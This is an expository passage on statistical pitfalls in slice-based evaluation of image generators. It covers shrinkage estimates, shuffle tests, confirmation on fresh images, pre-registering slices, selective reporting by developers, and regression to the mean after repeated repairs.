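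Medical researchers have tested shrinkage on a similar problem, estimating how well a treatment works in different groups of patients. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated clinical trials and found that shrinkage had a lower mean squared error in every scenario than estimating each group separately. It was also better at identifying a group for which the treatment didn't work.

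However, shrinkage can hide a real failure. If a cluster's rate drops to 50%, keeping two thirds of the gap gives an estimate of 63%, which is much too high. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) found this kind of bias in the 29 of its 150 simulated groups where the effect really differed, while separate estimates had almost no bias there. The horseshoe method reduces the problem by shrinking small differences strongly and large ones very little, and it had the lowest error in those 29 groups. An evaluator should report the measured rate next to the shrunken one so that a large drop stays visible.

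### Repeating the whole search on shuffled scores

Another approach, as in subset scanning, is to test what the search would find if there were no real differences between clusters. The evaluator repeatedly shuffles the passes and fails among the images and reruns the whole search after each shuffle. In the opening example, about 74% of the shuffles would produce a cluster with a pass rate of 84% or lower, so the street signs' result would be unremarkable.

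With 250 separate clusters, shuffling gives nearly the same threshold as Bonferroni, and a cluster would have to score 81.5% or lower to be significant. Shuffling is more useful when the slices overlap. If the evaluator tries 250, 500 and 1,000 clusters on the same images, Bonferroni counts 1,750 tests, even though many involve nearly the same images. Shuffling accounts for this overlap.

The repeated search has to include every choice the evaluator made, including the embedding and the measure. If an algorithm used the scores to form the slices, it has to form new ones after every shuffle. If a person browsed the clusters for an hour and stopped when something looked odd, the search can't be repeated 1,000 times. A significant result shows only that the worst cluster is worse than luck would explain, and its measured score is still likely to exaggerate how badly the generator does there.

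### Confirming a failure with new images

New images solve most of these problems, and a generator can make as many as the evaluator wants. The evaluator can explore the first batch freely, list a few suspicious clusters, and test only those on a second batch. The street signs would then score about 90%, and the false finding would usually disappear.

Testing shortlisted clusters on new images can also detect more real failures than a strict correction. Suppose the evaluator shortlists five clusters and tests each on 500 new images, using a significance level of 0.05/5 = 0.01. A cluster with a true pass rate of 85% would have about an 83% chance of being confirmed if it made the shortlist, compared with a 14% chance of being detected with a Bonferroni correction on the original 200 images. If each cluster holds 1/250 of the output, the evaluator needs to generate about 125,000 images, but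 can use the same batch for all five clusters.

Before generating new images, the evaluator has to write down how to assign them to the slice. For k-means, the evaluator only has to save the centres and assign each new image to the nearest one. For a type of image found with FINC, the evaluator saves the random vectors and the eigenvector, uses the first batch to choose a score cutoff, and counts the new images above it. KEN's eigenvectors can't sort new images, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so an evaluator who finds a type with KEN has to define it another way, such as by a label, before testing it.

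The rule also can't use the score being tested. Gao and colleagues show that the ordinary test of whether two clusters have different embeddings is still invalid after splitting the data. In the earlier example with one number per image, that number also determines whether a new image goes in the left or right half, so the averages of the new halves are again about 1.6 apart. Pass rates don't have this problem as long as the rule ignores whether an image passed.

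To support a claim about street signs in general, the second batch should include every picture of a street sign, including those outside the original cluster. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends using slice discovery to suggest a hypothesis and a slice containing all the relevant examples to test it. It cites Johnson and colleagues' finding that models that fail on the discovered slice often do fine on the complete one.

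### Real images run out

Many scores depend on real photographs, and the evaluator can't generate more of those. Suppose 1% of all real faces have sunglasses, but by chance the reference set of 20,000 contains only 160 instead of 200. A perfect generator makes 200 per 20,000 images, so it seems to make too many. NDB's test gives a z-score of 2.1. A new batch of 20,000 generated images will give about the same result, because the error is in the reference set. With 200,000 generated images, the z-score rises to 2.7, so the false finding looks more certain.

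To avoid this, the evaluator has to divide the real images before exploring, using one part to find problems and the other to confirm them. Both steps are then less precise, which is a particular problem for rare types of image. If the collection has 280 painted faces, each half gets about 140. Repeated splits can recover some of the lost precision. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the test set. The evaluator has to repeat the whole selection each time without the part being tested, and the chosen slices may differ between rounds.

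### Registering slices in advance

The easiest remedy is to write down the important slices before seeing any scores. With ten slices registered this way, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.0002, and the chance of detecting a true pass rate of 85% with the same 200 images rises from 14% to 38%. Clinical trials work in a similar way, and Wolbers and colleagues describe 10 to 30 pre-specified patient groups as typical.

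For a generator, good candidates for registration are the regions that were weak in earlier versions and those that matter most to users. The evaluator should also register the embedding, since changing it afterwards could change the slices or their scores. Registration doesn't help with failures that nobody expected, such as the face paint that surprised Ravel's users. But an evaluator can register ten slices, explore the rest, and label each result as registered or exploratory.

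### Flattering slices

A developer can also make a model look good by choosing which clusters to report after seeing the results. Suppose two versions are equally good in all 250 clusters, and each version is tested on 200 images per cluster. If the developer publishes only the ten clusters where the new version gained the most, chance alone will produce an average improvement of about 6 points.

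More images would remove this false gain, but they wouldn't prevent selective reporting. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat distortion of results and selective reporting of accurate results as separate kinds of bias. If a new version really is better at dogs and worse at hands, a developer who reports only the dogs publishes a correct number but misleads readers. No statistical correction can fix that, because the result for hands isn't in the paper.

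The experts whom Assogba and colleagues interviewed were already worried about selective reporting of individual images. They assumed that authors publish their best images, and few authors release a large unselected set. Publishing every slice's score, along with its images and the rule that defines it, would let readers check whether the highlighted slices are typical.

### Repairing the same slices again and again

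Repeated repairs can mislead even an honest developer, because a slice chosen for its bad score will usually score better on new images even if the model hasn't changed. If street signs score 84% by bad luck, the next version will probably score about 90% on new images, and the developer may think that last week's change fixed them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example from neuroscience, in which researchers group neurons by their initial activity and the least active ones then seem to become more active. Testing both the old and new versions on new images shows how much of the improvement is real.

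The second problem is that the developer may try many repairs and keep the one with the best score. Suppose a slice has a true pass rate of 80%, and twenty attempted repairs all do nothing. If the developer tests each on 200 images, the best score will be about 85% by chance. The developer then releases that repair and reports an improvement of 5 points, although the true pass rate is still 80%.

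A repair may also work only on the prompts used to test it. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it draws 30 known prompts about street signs correctly, it may handle other prompts no better than before. New images from the same prompts won't reveal this, so the evaluator needs new prompts. One solution is to keep a second set of prompts and real images that nobody uses during development, and test on it only before a release. Each use gives the developer some information about that set, so it needs replacing from time to time.

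### Whether exploration needs correction

One could argue that much of this is unnecessary for a tool like Ravel. Assogba and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses, and a hypothesis can be false without doing much harm. Goeman and Solari similarly write that exploratory research can be "mild", because it tolerates some false findings that later experiments will rule out, and that researchers can choose what to follow up after seeing the data.

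A false lead also usually does less harm than a missed failure, so the uncorrected list is clearly better for deciding where to look. In the example with 25 bad clusters, a developer who applied no correction would look at about 21 clusters and find 15 real problems. With a Bonferroni correction, the developer would find only three or four.

But this works only if someone does the later experiment. Goeman and Solari note that even exploratory researchers want some protection from following too many false leads, and confirmation is expensive when it requires human judges or scarce real photographs. People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat a hypothesis, so "the street signs may be worse and need checking" can easily become "the model passes only 84% of street signs". A sensible compromise is for evaluators to report unconfirmed clusters without scores, or with shrunken scores,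 and to say how many clusters and settings they tried.
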